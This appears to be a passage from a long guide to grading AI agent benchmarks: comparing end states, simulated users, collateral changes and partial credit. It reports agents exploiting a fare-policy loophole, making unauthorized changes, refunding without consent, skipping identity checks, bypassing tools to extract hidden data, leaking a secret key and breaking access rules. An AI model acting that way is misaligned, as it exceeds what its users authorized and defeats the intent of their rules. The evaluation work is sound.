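Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Scores barely changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks that they could not solve before. The limit also affects which approach succeeds. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library,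 which needs far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten trials on each.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. It noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but did not measure this formally.

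Terminal-Bench 4.0 (August 2026) used the same method. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then looked for a setting that would not affect the scores. They gave every task a time limit of eight hours and raised the processor and memory allowances. According to Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to the project, testing had shown that some tasks failed because they had too few resources. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached the limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

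A change in resources now requires a new major version of Terminal-Bench and new trials, as a change in the tasks does. If only the grader changes, regrading the old trials is enough.

Generous time limits suit a public comparison of what models can do. But if a team's product stops an agent after ten minutes, the team should test the agent with the same limit. Otherwise, it will count successes that customers would never see.

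### The simulated user

Two customer-service trials can start from identical records on identical computers and still diverge, because the simulated user may write something different each time. In τ²-bench, this user receives general guidelines and a private brief describing the customer's goal, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and sometimes a personality. One telecom customer is an office administrator who is comfortable with her phone, and another is a retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Barres and colleagues found that agents tended to do better with the administrator. Testers want this variation because real customers differ too, but they don't want the simulated user to depart from its brief.

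Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation for such departures. They called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible and benign if the agent could still succeed. Besides the retail and telecom errors described earlier, they found mistakes in 47 of 100 airline conversations. Of these, 13 were critical, so a flawless agent could have passed at most 87 trials.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the choice of user model affects an agent's score. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven models took turns playing the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. About half of this spread came from one user model, GPT-5.4-mini, without which the lowest score was 72.0%. Each model played each task only once, so chance also accounts for some of the differences.

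Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the users followed their instructions, and found at least one violation in 24.4% of the trials that the agent passed. The most common violation was giving information too early. One customer opened the conversation with his name and phone number, although the guidelines say to wait until the agent asks. Giving information early hardly affected the pass rate, but agents that succeeded with such users made about one fewer tool call on average, so they had passed an easier version of the task. Users abandoned or changed the goal much less often, but pass rates were about 52 percentage points lower when they did.

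A user can also invent events. In one telecom conversation, the customer said that a picture message had gone through, although the last check on the phone had failed. An agent that cannot see the phone may reasonably stop there and fail the trial. The 24.4% figure probably misses some violations, because a language model judged the conversations. A separate mechanical check found 54 telecom trials in which the user had not made a required change to the phone, and the judge had found nothing wrong in 23 of them.

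A simulated user can follow its brief and still be unrealistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as users, reaching 77.8% at best. The simulated customers were more cooperative and forthcoming than the people were. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

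Testers can't correct scores obtained with simulated users by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error varies. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated trials, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, since tasks chosen for their extreme results in five trials tend to give less extreme results in new ones.

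Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find out who was responsible. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the simulated failures and 62% of the human ones. An agent in a real shop must handle confused people, so it would be wrong to remove every difficult customer from a test. A simulated customer that contradicts its brief is different, because the answer key no longer describes what that customer asked for.

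Testers can reduce these errors by giving the simulated user tools that return the real state of its phone or account, as in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Better instructions may not be enough. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a user model's prompt to make the model act more like a person, some behaviors improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Testers comparing agents should at least use the same user model and prompt for every agent and report both. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulated users and checking whether the agents rank in the same order when people do a smaller set, with easy and hard tasks from every domain.

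## How is the actual end state compared with the expected one?

The records an agent leaves often differ from the answer key even when the agent has done the job correctly. Suppose a customer of an online shop returns a kettle and a mug, and the agent should refund $40.00 and $12.50 to her card. The agent refunds both amounts, but it starts with the mug, while the reference solution starts with the kettle. The shop's software also gives each return a random ID and records the current time, so the IDs and times differ as well.

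| | Answer key | What the agent left |
|---|---|---|
| First row of the returns table | RT-518, kettle, $40.00, 10:02 | RT-877, mug, $12.50, 10:05 |
| Second row of the returns table | RT-203, mug, $12.50, 10:03 | RT-142, kettle, $40.00, 10:06 |

None of these differences matters to the customer, so the agent should pass. Call this the clean trial. In another trial, the careless one, the agent makes the same refunds but also changes the customer's address from 14 Mill Lane to 41 Mill Lane, which nobody asked for. The careless trial should fail. The main methods of comparison, from strictest to loosest, give different verdicts:

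| Method | Clean trial | Careless trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality of the whole database | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| Normalized difference, ignoring IDs, times and row order | Pass | Fail |
| Assertions about the two refunds | Pass | Pass (wrong) |
| Tests run on the finished system | Pass | Fail only if a test involves the address |

### Exact equality

τ-bench uses the strictest method. Yao and colleagues calculate the reward for a trial as

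r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text, such as the two figures in the water-bottle task. Each factor is otherwise 0, so the agent has to meet both conditions.

A program can compare two large databases quickly by comparing their hashes. Changing a single character changes the hash, so equal hashes mean that the databases are, for practical purposes, identical. Unequal hashes don't show what differs. Both refund trials would fail, and a tester couldn't tell from the hashes that one database contains a wrong address and the other contains nothing wrong. The databases are worth saving too, so that someone can look into the failures.

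Exact equality works for τ-bench because Yao and colleagues built the environment around it. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same records always has the same effect, and each customer's brief is meant to allow only one outcome. A team could adapt the online shop similarly by freezing the clock, deriving each return's ID from the order and item numbers, and sorting the rows before hashing them. The clean trial would then pass. Numbering the returns in sequence would not be enough, because the numbers would depend on the order in which the agent processed the items.

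Even in a deterministic environment, an exact comparison can fail a correct trial because two values differ only in type. If the answer key stores the number of bags as the text "2" and the agent enters the number 2, the comparison treats them as different. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* omits airline tasks known to be faulty, including some whose expected values contain type errors.

### Normalized difference

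A normalized difference removes or rewrites the details that can vary between correct trials, then compares everything else. For the refund, the program drops the return IDs and the times. It then counts how often each remaining row occurs in each database, which makes the order of the rows irrelevant. If E is the resulting collection of expected rows and A is the collection of actual rows, the program computes

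missing = E − A and unexpected = A − E

and the trial passes if both are empty. In the clean trial, E and A each contain one $40.00 refund for a kettle and one $12.50 refund for a mug, so nothing is left over. In the careless trial, the customer's row with 14 Mill Lane is missing and a row with 41 Mill Lane is unexpected. This tells the tester exactly what went wrong.

The program has to count how many times each row appears in each database. Suppose the agent refunds the kettle twice. Once the program has dropped the IDs and times, the two refunds look identical, and a comparison that ignores repetition would treat them as one. Mathematicians call a collection that keeps count of repeated members a *multiset*.

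The hard part is choosing what to ignore. Take a simulated hotel whose agent books rooms, reserves restaurant tables and records disputes. Its comparator can reasonably leave out three groups of columns:

- IDs and confirmation codes that the software generates at random.
- Totals and taxes that the software calculates from the room type, dates and extras. The comparator already checks those inputs, so checking the totals would test the software's arithmetic and not the agent.
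- Notes and summaries in free text, which two competent agents will word differently.

The comparator checks every other column by default. This is safer than listing the columns to compare. If a developer adds a column and forgets to update the comparator, the worst result is a visible false fail, whereas a comparator that used a list would silently ignore the new column.

Each exclusion needs a reason that holds for the task. The quiet-room task tests whether the agent enters the right special request, so leaving out free text would let an agent pass with that field empty. Leaving out totals is safe only if the software calculates them. If the agent types in a refund amount, the comparator has to check it. The comparator also has to check the date of a stay, though it can ignore the time when the software saved the booking.

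IDs that connect one table to another need different treatment. In many databases, an arbitrary number called a *surrogate key* identifies each row, and other tables use that number to refer to it. If the hotel has two identical king rooms with sea views, 204 and 207, an agent that books either one is correct. Comparing room numbers would reject one of these bookings, while ignoring them would also accept a booking for a single room facing the parking lot. The comparator should look up each room number and replace it with the details the guest cares about, here the room type and view.

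An easy way to find candidates for the ignore list is to run the reference solution twice, perhaps with its independent steps in a different order, and compare the two end states. Any difference is unrelated to whether the agent did the task properly.

A comparator can also work from the starting state, without a complete expected database. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It lists every row that the agent added, deleted or updated, then checks this list against assertions about the expected changes. Each assertion specifies the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the number of matching changes. For the kettle, an assertion would require exactly one new row in the returns table with that item and an amount of $40.00. The row's random ID doesn't matter, because no condition applies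 to it.

A rule that Pysklo and colleagues call the "closed-world invariant" makes this method strict. Every change must either match an assertion or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the task. The new address in the careless trial matches no assertion, so the trial fails even though nobody predicted that mistake. A condition can also require a field to contain a certain phrase, which suits the quiet-room request better than requiring an exact match or ignoring the text.

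### Comparing individual values

Two records can hold the same information in different formats. The business-software company ServiceNow rewrote the graders for WebArena to allow for this. *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives an example in which an agent has to report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent writes "Jan" and "Feb" but spells out "March" and "April", and it gives the first count as 12 where the answer key has 12.0. The comparator converts months to full lowercase names and counts to decimals, then requires an exact match. It saves the original answer beside the converted one, so a person can check whether the conversion caused an error.

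Comparing the two states requires a separate rule for each type of data. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* includes rules for currency symbols and separators, dates in several formats, durations such as "1h 30m", and capital letters and common abbreviations in addresses. These rules replace two less reliable methods in the original graders: a language model's judgment, and a search for the expected text anywhere in the answer, which would accept "112" when the expected answer is "12".

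*WebArena Verified*, the paper on this project, reports that the revised version reduced false failures by about 11% for one baseline agent. The project also corrected answer keys and clarified requests, so better comparison explains only part of the improvement.

Some conversions can hide real errors. Ignoring capital letters is harmless when comparing the name of a month but not a password, and treating an empty field as zero would make an unknown balance look like a balance of zero. The order of a list doesn't matter for the items in a shopping basket, but it does for a ranking of best-selling products. *TimeWarp* (2026), a set of web tasks, has matching rules for both ordered and unordered lists. If a task needs several rules, the answer must satisfy all of them.

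For numbers, a comparator can accept any value x that is close enough to the expected value y:

|x − y| ≤ ε

The tolerance ε should depend on the task. A count of orders needs no tolerance, and neither does money stored as a whole number of cents. If the database stores money as floating-point numbers, ε should be less than half a cent, just enough to absorb rounding errors such as 0.1 + 0.2 giving 0.30000000000000004. A tolerance of 1% would let an agent be $50 off on a $5,000 refund. Map coordinates need some tolerance, which ServiceNow's comparator allows.

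Rounding both numbers before comparing them can give a different result from using a tolerance. The values 12.504 and 12.506 differ by only 0.002, but they round to 12.50 and 12.51. A tolerance also makes unordered rows harder to compare, because the program can no longer count identical ones. Suppose the expected values are 10.0 and 10.6, the actual values are 10.3 and 9.8, and ε is 0.5. A program that pairs 10.0 with 10.3 is left with 10.6 and 9.8, which are too far apart, but pairing 10.0 with 9.8 and 10.6 with 10.3 works. The program must therefore search for a pairing that covers every row instead of accepting the first match for each.

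Graders must allow for even more variation in files from desktop applications. XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, repaired many of the benchmark's graders in 2025. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the new graders ignore a dollar sign that does not change a spreadsheet cell's content, and they accept a range of shades when a task asks for a color such as purple. They compare images in PDF files using short codes that represent how each picture looks, so a few different pixels do not cause a failure.

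### Assertions and executable tests

Many graders check only a few named fields. Anthropic's example grader for a refund task requires a support ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed". These two checks alone would accept a refund of any amount. The grader also requires a call to the refund tool for at most $100, but a $1 refund would satisfy that too.

More precise assertions could require a $40.00 refund for the kettle and a $12.50 refund for the mug. The clean trial would then pass whatever its IDs and row order, without an ignore list. But the careless trial would pass too, because no assertion checks the address. Adding a closed-world rule would catch the address change and any other change the assertions don't list.

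Executable tests go a step further from the stored records. Instead of reading fields, they run the finished system and check how it behaves. An author can sort the tests by their results on the starting state s₀ and the end state s_H:

| Kind of test | Result on s₀ | Required result on s_H |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | Fail | Pass |
| Pass-to-pass | Pass | Pass |

The fail-to-pass tests show that the agent made the requested change, and the pass-to-pass tests show that it did not break anything they cover. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent has to fix a login system that lets people in with an empty password. Two tests check that the system rejects empty and missing passwords. An agent could pass both by making the system reject every password, so the task also needs a pass-to-pass test in which a user logs in with the correct password.

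The refund task could use the same structure. A test that checks whether the customer's refunds total $52.50 fails at the start and should pass at the end, while a test that checks whether the shop would send her next parcel to 14 Mill Lane should pass both times. The careless trial fails the second test, but only because the test's author thought to check the address.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 24 tasks ranging from travel booking to software repair. It checks programs with some tests that the agent can run and others that it cannot see. When a task is to reorganize a program without changing what it does, the grader can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs. A separate check confirms that the agent left protected files alone.

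### More than one correct end state

Normalization handles different ways of recording one result, but some requests have several correct results. In one OSWorld task, the agent must join two CSV files (tables stored as plain text), but the instructions don't specify what to do with the header rows. The agent might keep both headers or only the first. XLANG Lab decided that the grader must give full marks for any valid way of joining the files.

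The simplest way to allow for more than one correct end state is to store several expected results and pass the agent if it matches any of them. XLANG Lab did this for many repaired tasks. A list also works for a task that asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, where the blank line between them can have either spacing. But a task with six independent choices and two acceptable options for each needs a list of 64 entries, and leaving one out causes a false fail.

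When the agent has more choices, it is easier to write conditions than to list every acceptable end state, as in Rana and Ivanov's warehouse example. In one of Zhu, Wang and colleagues' travel tasks, the final records must contain exactly one valid ticket each way and one hotel stay that meets the traveler's requirements, all within the budget. The agent can choose any itinerary that satisfies these conditions. In an invoice task, by contrast, the set of invoices the agent posts must equal the set that matches the purchase orders and delivery records. Only one set does, so the condition is as strict as an exact comparison of the posted invoices.

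The words "exactly one" matter because agents sometimes repeat an action that has already worked. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested for this in 12 of their tasks, where the first attempt at a refund, booking or similar operation returned an ambiguous reply, such as "pending". The operation had gone through in half of the trials. An agent that retried without checking could leave two refunds, and one that assumed success could leave none. The 15 models completed 67 of the 180 trials in which the operation had gone through, but only 14 of the 180 in which it had not. These were open-weight models that could run on a single workstation or graphics card, so the results don't show how the strongest agents would perform.

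Conditions can be too strict or too loose, and a passing reference solution doesn't reveal either problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had four reviewers write other legitimate solutions to see whether the graders would wrongly reject them. They also wrote 147 deliberately wrong solutions and confirmed that each failed the check it was designed to fail. A second grading program, written separately, agreed with the first on whether the agent had reached the goal in all 1,080 trials. This agreement is good evidence that the grading code follows the task descriptions, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the descriptions, because both programs follow them.

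The remaining option is to tighten the request until only one result is correct. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* recommends writing the required output format into the task, where the agent can see it. XLANG Lab added file formats, exact paths and measurements to some of its requests, but preferred to change the grader where possible so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones.

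Making a request more specific changes what the task tests. If the instructions explain how to treat the header rows, the task no longer tests whether an agent notices the problem. It makes sense to add a detail when the person asking would have a preference and normally state it, and to accept alternatives when they would not care.

### The flight that Opus 4.5 rebooked

Sometimes the disagreement is about what the policy allows, as in the τ²-bench task where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole. A customer asks to change a flight booked with a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so in the answer key, the agent refuses and leaves the booking unchanged. But according to the technology news site The Decoder, the policy also allowed cabin upgrades on every reservation, including basic economy. The agent could upgrade the ticket and then change the flight under the new cabin's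 rules.

The grader failed the agent because the booking had changed. Whether that verdict was right depends on what the airline wants, which a better comparison could not have settled. If the airline is happy to sell an upgrade to anyone who wants a different flight, the customer gets what she needs, the airline earns more, and the result is a false fail. If the airline wants basic economy passengers to keep their original flights, the agent has defeated the purpose of the rule and should fail.

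In the model's system card, a report published at its release, Anthropic describes the behavior as helpful but also as following the letter of an instruction rather than its spirit. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to state that it was meant to prevent flight changes by any route, the model stopped using the loophole. Anthropic also advised against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

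An author who discovers such a case should first decide what the policy is for. If the upgrade is acceptable, the answer key needs a second correct end state, perhaps one that counts only if the customer agreed to the price. If it is not, the policy should explicitly forbid it. If the policy stays ambiguous and the test accepts only a refusal, the test penalizes the agents that read the policy most closely.

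### Collateral changes

The careless refund is an example of a collateral change, and graders differ in how they look for these. AppWorld's tests examine the state of the simulated apps, and according to Li and colleagues, the tests accept alternative solutions and detect collateral changes. ThinkingBox stores forbidden changes with each task. In its insurance tasks, for instance, the agent may update a claim but must not alter the customer's coverage unless the task allows it.

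Salesforce's CRMAgentBench, which tests agents on customer-management work, is equally strict. A task succeeds only if every check passes, including the check for unintended changes. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Banerjee describes an agent that fails because it refunds the correct invoice but also modifies another customer's record. An agent that reaches the right result with a forbidden tool also fails.

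In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the whole database to be identical to the expected one, so a wrong address would fail the trial. Pysklo and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they write that τ-bench checks only the target state and not whether the agent changed anything unrelated. However, τ-bench's reward does not measure collateral changes separately. An agent that refunds the wrong amount and one that refunds the right amount but damages another record both score 0, although the people responsible for the shop would want to know which had happened.

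*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does measure the two separately. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each one lists the changes that the user has authorized. A grader collects every successful change the agent made and subtracts the authorized ones, along with a few routine bookkeeping changes:

collateral changes = changes made − (authorized changes ∪ bookkeeping changes)

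In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a single occurrence of a repeating meeting. If the agent cancels that occurrence and then the whole series, it has reached the goal but also made a collateral change. Eleven models attempted each task once, for 2,211 trials. They made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of all trials and in 12.8% of those that reached the goal.

The 12.8% figure overstates how often an agent does the requested work and then something extra. It includes 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. The correct response is to ask which one the user means, so any change counts as unauthorized. These tasks have no goal conditions, so the grader counts the goal as reached whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the trials that reached the goal included an unauthorized change.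 A company handling thousands of requests a day would still notice that rate.

Models with similar success rates could differ greatly in how often they made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of trials, but DeepSeek V3.2 made such changes in 23.9% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. These results reflect a weakness of checking only the goal conditions, though *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents them as a weakness of judging agents by the final state. If the environment stores the calendar and all sent messages, a comparison of the whole state would catch both the canceled series and the wrongly forwarded email.

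These rates also depend on where the author draws the line between authorized and unauthorized changes. One task asks the agent to move a review meeting that includes people from outside the company to 11 a.m. Sending them an updated invitation counts as a collateral change because the user did not ask for it, though in many offices people would be annoyed if the agent moved the meeting without telling them. A comparator can find the invitation, but the author has to decide whether it belongs in the answer key, and the request or the policy should make that decision clear to the agent.

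## What does the end state leave out?

Comparing records shows only what the agent changed, and only those changes that were still in place when it stopped. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, divide an agent's actions into reading information, writing to the records and communicating with the user. Only the writes affect the database. If an agent makes n writes and nobody else changes anything, the end state is

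s_H = wₙ(… w₂(w₁(s₀)) …)

What the agent read or said appears nowhere in this expression, and two different series of writes can produce the same s_H.

When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, they wrote that a reward of 1 might be a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for success. In their example, an agent issues a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires. The order's status changes to "return requested" whether or not the customer agreed.

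### What a correct record can hide

Suppose the online shop's agent refunds exactly $40.00 for the kettle and $12.50 for the mug, and the database matches the answer key. The agent could still have done any of the following:

| What the agent did | Added check |
|---|---|
| Issued the refund before the customer agreed to it | Find the refund call in the transcript and ask a judge model whether the customer had consented by then |
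| Opened another customer's profile along the way | Forbid calls that read records belonging to anyone else |
| Changed the address to a wrong one, then changed it back | Compare every entry in an event log with the permitted changes |
| Gave the customer the wrong date for the refund | Ask a judge model one yes/no question about the message |
| Never looked up whether the return period had ended | Require a lookup of the order before the refund |

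A program can check some of these rules on its own. If the policy requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an account, the program confirms that the transcript shows a successful identity check before the first write. Consent is harder to check because customers agree in many different words, so a model has to read what they said.

Detecting temporary changes requires an event log, which records every change in order. Suppose an agent cancels a guest's hotel room by mistake and immediately books it again. The guest ends up with the same booking because nobody else in the test wants the room, but in a real hotel another guest might have taken it. The environment should write the log itself, because agents sometimes bypass the tools provided. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks, found that GPT-5.5 extracted hidden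 application data in 16 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, mostly from the browser's internal state.

τ-bench checks the agent's explanations by searching for required text, which is a weak test. In the water-bottle task, an agent that mixed up the savings from the two options would still pass, because both figures would be in its messages. In the quiet-room task, Microsoft gives its judge model only the agent's reply and a single yes/no question. It is fairly easy to test such a narrow question in advance on replies that people have already labeled. Yuan and colleagues do this for their own judge, using correct results and wrong ones that look similar.

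Test writers can catch a lucky guess without checking the agent's steps by adding a second version of the task in which the return period has ended. An agent that gives refunds without checking whether the period has ended will pass the first version and fail the second, while a careful agent can pass both, whatever steps it takes.

### How many passes hide a violation?

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, with four trials per task. A judge model, GPT-5, read each transcript along with the policy and the correct result. A trial counted as a clean success only if it passed τ-bench's own test and the agent also followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

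| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: clean successes | Airline: all successes | Airline: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. The stricter standard changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral-Large-3 had been ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking.

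The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. They report no similar check of the successes that the judge accepted, so the true share of violations could be higher. The conditions also treat very different faults alike. Of GPT-5's airline violations, 35% were breaches of the policy and 30% were wrong statements about it. A company would probably want to know about both, but an agent that cancels a ticket against policy is a more urgent problem than one that misquotes a baggage rule.

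Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found violations in an even larger share of successes, but many were trivial. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned the full reward in 58 of the τ²-bench trials they examined, and it broke at least one rule in 48 of these. Of its 723 violations across all trials, successful or not, 449 were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one trial, the agent correctly canceled two flights that a customer had booked by mistake, but AgentPex marked it down for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

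An airline would hardly care about that remark, but it would care that o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity in seven instances. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop paying attention if a tool reports minor and serious violations together, and that overlapping rules can penalize one mistake twice. It makes more sense to fail a trial only for serious violations and list the rest separately.

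### Is the evidence part of the answer?

Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that the path an agent takes through the evidence is part of its answer. Suppose someone asks whether Morgan, an employee, could have known on March 5 that a client was likely to leave. The agent finds a report dated March 12 that warns of this, and answers yes. Even if the answer happens to be right, the agent based it on a report Morgan could not have seen by March 5.

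GroundEval compares a log of the agent's searches and reads with a contract. The contract states where the agent must look and which documents a given person could open on a given date. A program scores the answer and the path separately, then combines the scores:

S = (w_a × S_answer + w_p × S_path) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke access or date rules. A v of 0.5 reduces the combined score to a quarter. The weights depend on the question. When an agent has to establish that something did not happen, the answer counts for 0.3 and the path for 0.7, because a "no" is worth little if the agent never looked.

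Flynt describes three failures by DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a simulated company:

- The agent had to say whether a colleague named Jamie had been involved in creating a wiki page on a certain date. It said no without opening the relevant page, which existed. Two judge models that saw only the question and the reply gave it 0.85 and 0.90. GroundEval scored the answer 0.
- The agent had to say whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. It found that she had attended a meeting with the same people and concluded that she could read the meeting transcripts. Her role gave her no such access, and the agent committed seven violations by reading transcripts itself.
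- The agent had to say whether an incident had led to a contact with an outside party. It opened a ticket that pointed to the connecting message thread, did not open the thread, and decided that the events were unrelated.

In all three cases, both the answer and the path were wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught them. Like Advani's tests, the cases show that fluent prose can mislead a judge model. But Flynt's main claim is about right answers that rest on evidence the agent should not have used, and none of the three cases is an example. The wider results are also hard to interpret, because on two of the three types of question the agent scored lower when it could search the records than when it could not. This may mean that the questions or the scoring are flawed.

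The usual objection to checking the path is that it rejects valid routes, as the fixed list of calls does in the quiet-room task. Flynt responds that a contract sets boundaries, not a sequence of steps. This is a good answer for prohibitions. If human resources staff may not read meeting transcripts, a program can forbid those reads and accept any other route.

This works less well for required searches. The contract for the wiki question lists eleven documents, but an agent that opened the one relevant page would already know the answer. Flynt's software also drafts each contract from the log of a trial, and a person then corrects the draft. If the agent in that trial skipped a necessary check, the reviewer has to notice the omission. AgentPex has a similar weakness. After the agent canceled the two flights, AgentPex penalized it for not looking up the reservations again, a step that came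 from a plan written by AgentPex's own model. Requiring a step only if the policy demands it or the task can't be done properly without it can prevent most of these errors.

### Coded graders and judge models

Some of these checks need a judge model anyway, so using one to grade everything might be simpler. For *OpenComputer*, Wei and colleagues compared a judge model with a coded grader. They had people decide which completed trials of 120 desktop tasks had succeeded, then ran both graders on the same trials with the same checklist. The coded grader read the applications' files and settings. The judge model read the agent's actions, picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more screenshots.

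| Agreement with people | Coded grader | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Individual items on the checklist | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because one wrong item can reverse the verdict, and the tasks in *OpenComputer* have about seven items each. Many of the judge's mistakes involved details that are hard to see. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task called for two adjacent cells. This looked almost right on the screen, but a program reading the file could detect the difference immediately.

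The coded graders were less accurate before Wei and colleagues repaired them. They agreed with people on about 85% of the tasks, only 6 points more than the judge model did. A judge model also helped find the faults. In a separate set of 450 simple tasks, the coded grader and a model's assessment disagreed on 159. Faults in the coded grader explained 76 of these cases, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of those. In one photo-editing task, the grader looked for the photos' tags in the wrong database file and failed an agent that had applied them correctly.

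The comparison also favored code in two ways. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with criteria that a program could not check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. The judge also worked from screenshots, so a model that could open the files might have done better. For results that a program can read, the evidence still supports using a coded grader, and using a model's verdicts to find bugs in that grader.

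### Partial credit

All-or-nothing grading hides how far an agent got. If a task has 27 requirements, an agent that meets 26 of them receives the same zero as one that meets none. This matters more as tasks get longer, and the median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Yuan and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. When the agent stops, the grader checks the end state against all of them, in no particular order. Full completion still requires the agent to meet every checkpoint, while the partial score is in effect a weighted sum:

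partial score = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a_m c_m

Here cᵢ is 1 when the agent has met checkpoint i and 0 otherwise, and the weights a₁ to a_m add up to 1. Programs check most of the conditions, and judge models account for 11.53% of the total score.

The two scores are far apart. In June 2026 the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen-CUA-Max. By early December, a run of Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.33% of tasks fully completed and a partial score of 77.67%. The leaderboard did not yet list newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

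A high partial score can come from finishing many tasks or from getting partway through many others. To separate these, subtract the completed tasks, which earn full credit, and divide what remains by the share of tasks left unfinished:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
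| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

An agent with a partial score of 78% may have missed the part of the task that makes the rest useful. In one task, for example, the agent has to gather receipts and submit an expense claim. A claim with the wrong account code could earn most of the credit, but the employee would not get the money until somebody found and fixed the mistake.

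Partial credit can also change how agents compare. Claude Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score. Yuan and colleagues found that strong agents' partial scores fell in a narrow band, from 41% to 54%, while their full completion ranged from 8% to 20%. In *OpenComputer*, by contrast, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by more on average credit (12 points) than on full completion (4 points).

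The score depends on how the author divides the task into checkpoints. Splitting an easy step into five raises every agent's score unless the author reduces the weight of each one. A checkpoint may also reward the wrong result. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the points along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

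Checkpoints for the requested work do not measure side effects either. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site without noticing that it contained a secret key. Another had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. Yuan and colleagues look for such damage with eight separate safety checks, because it may not affect the task score. Partial scores help show where an agent gets stuck, but full completion is the better headline figure for anyone deciding whether to give an agent the work.

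### When there is no database to check

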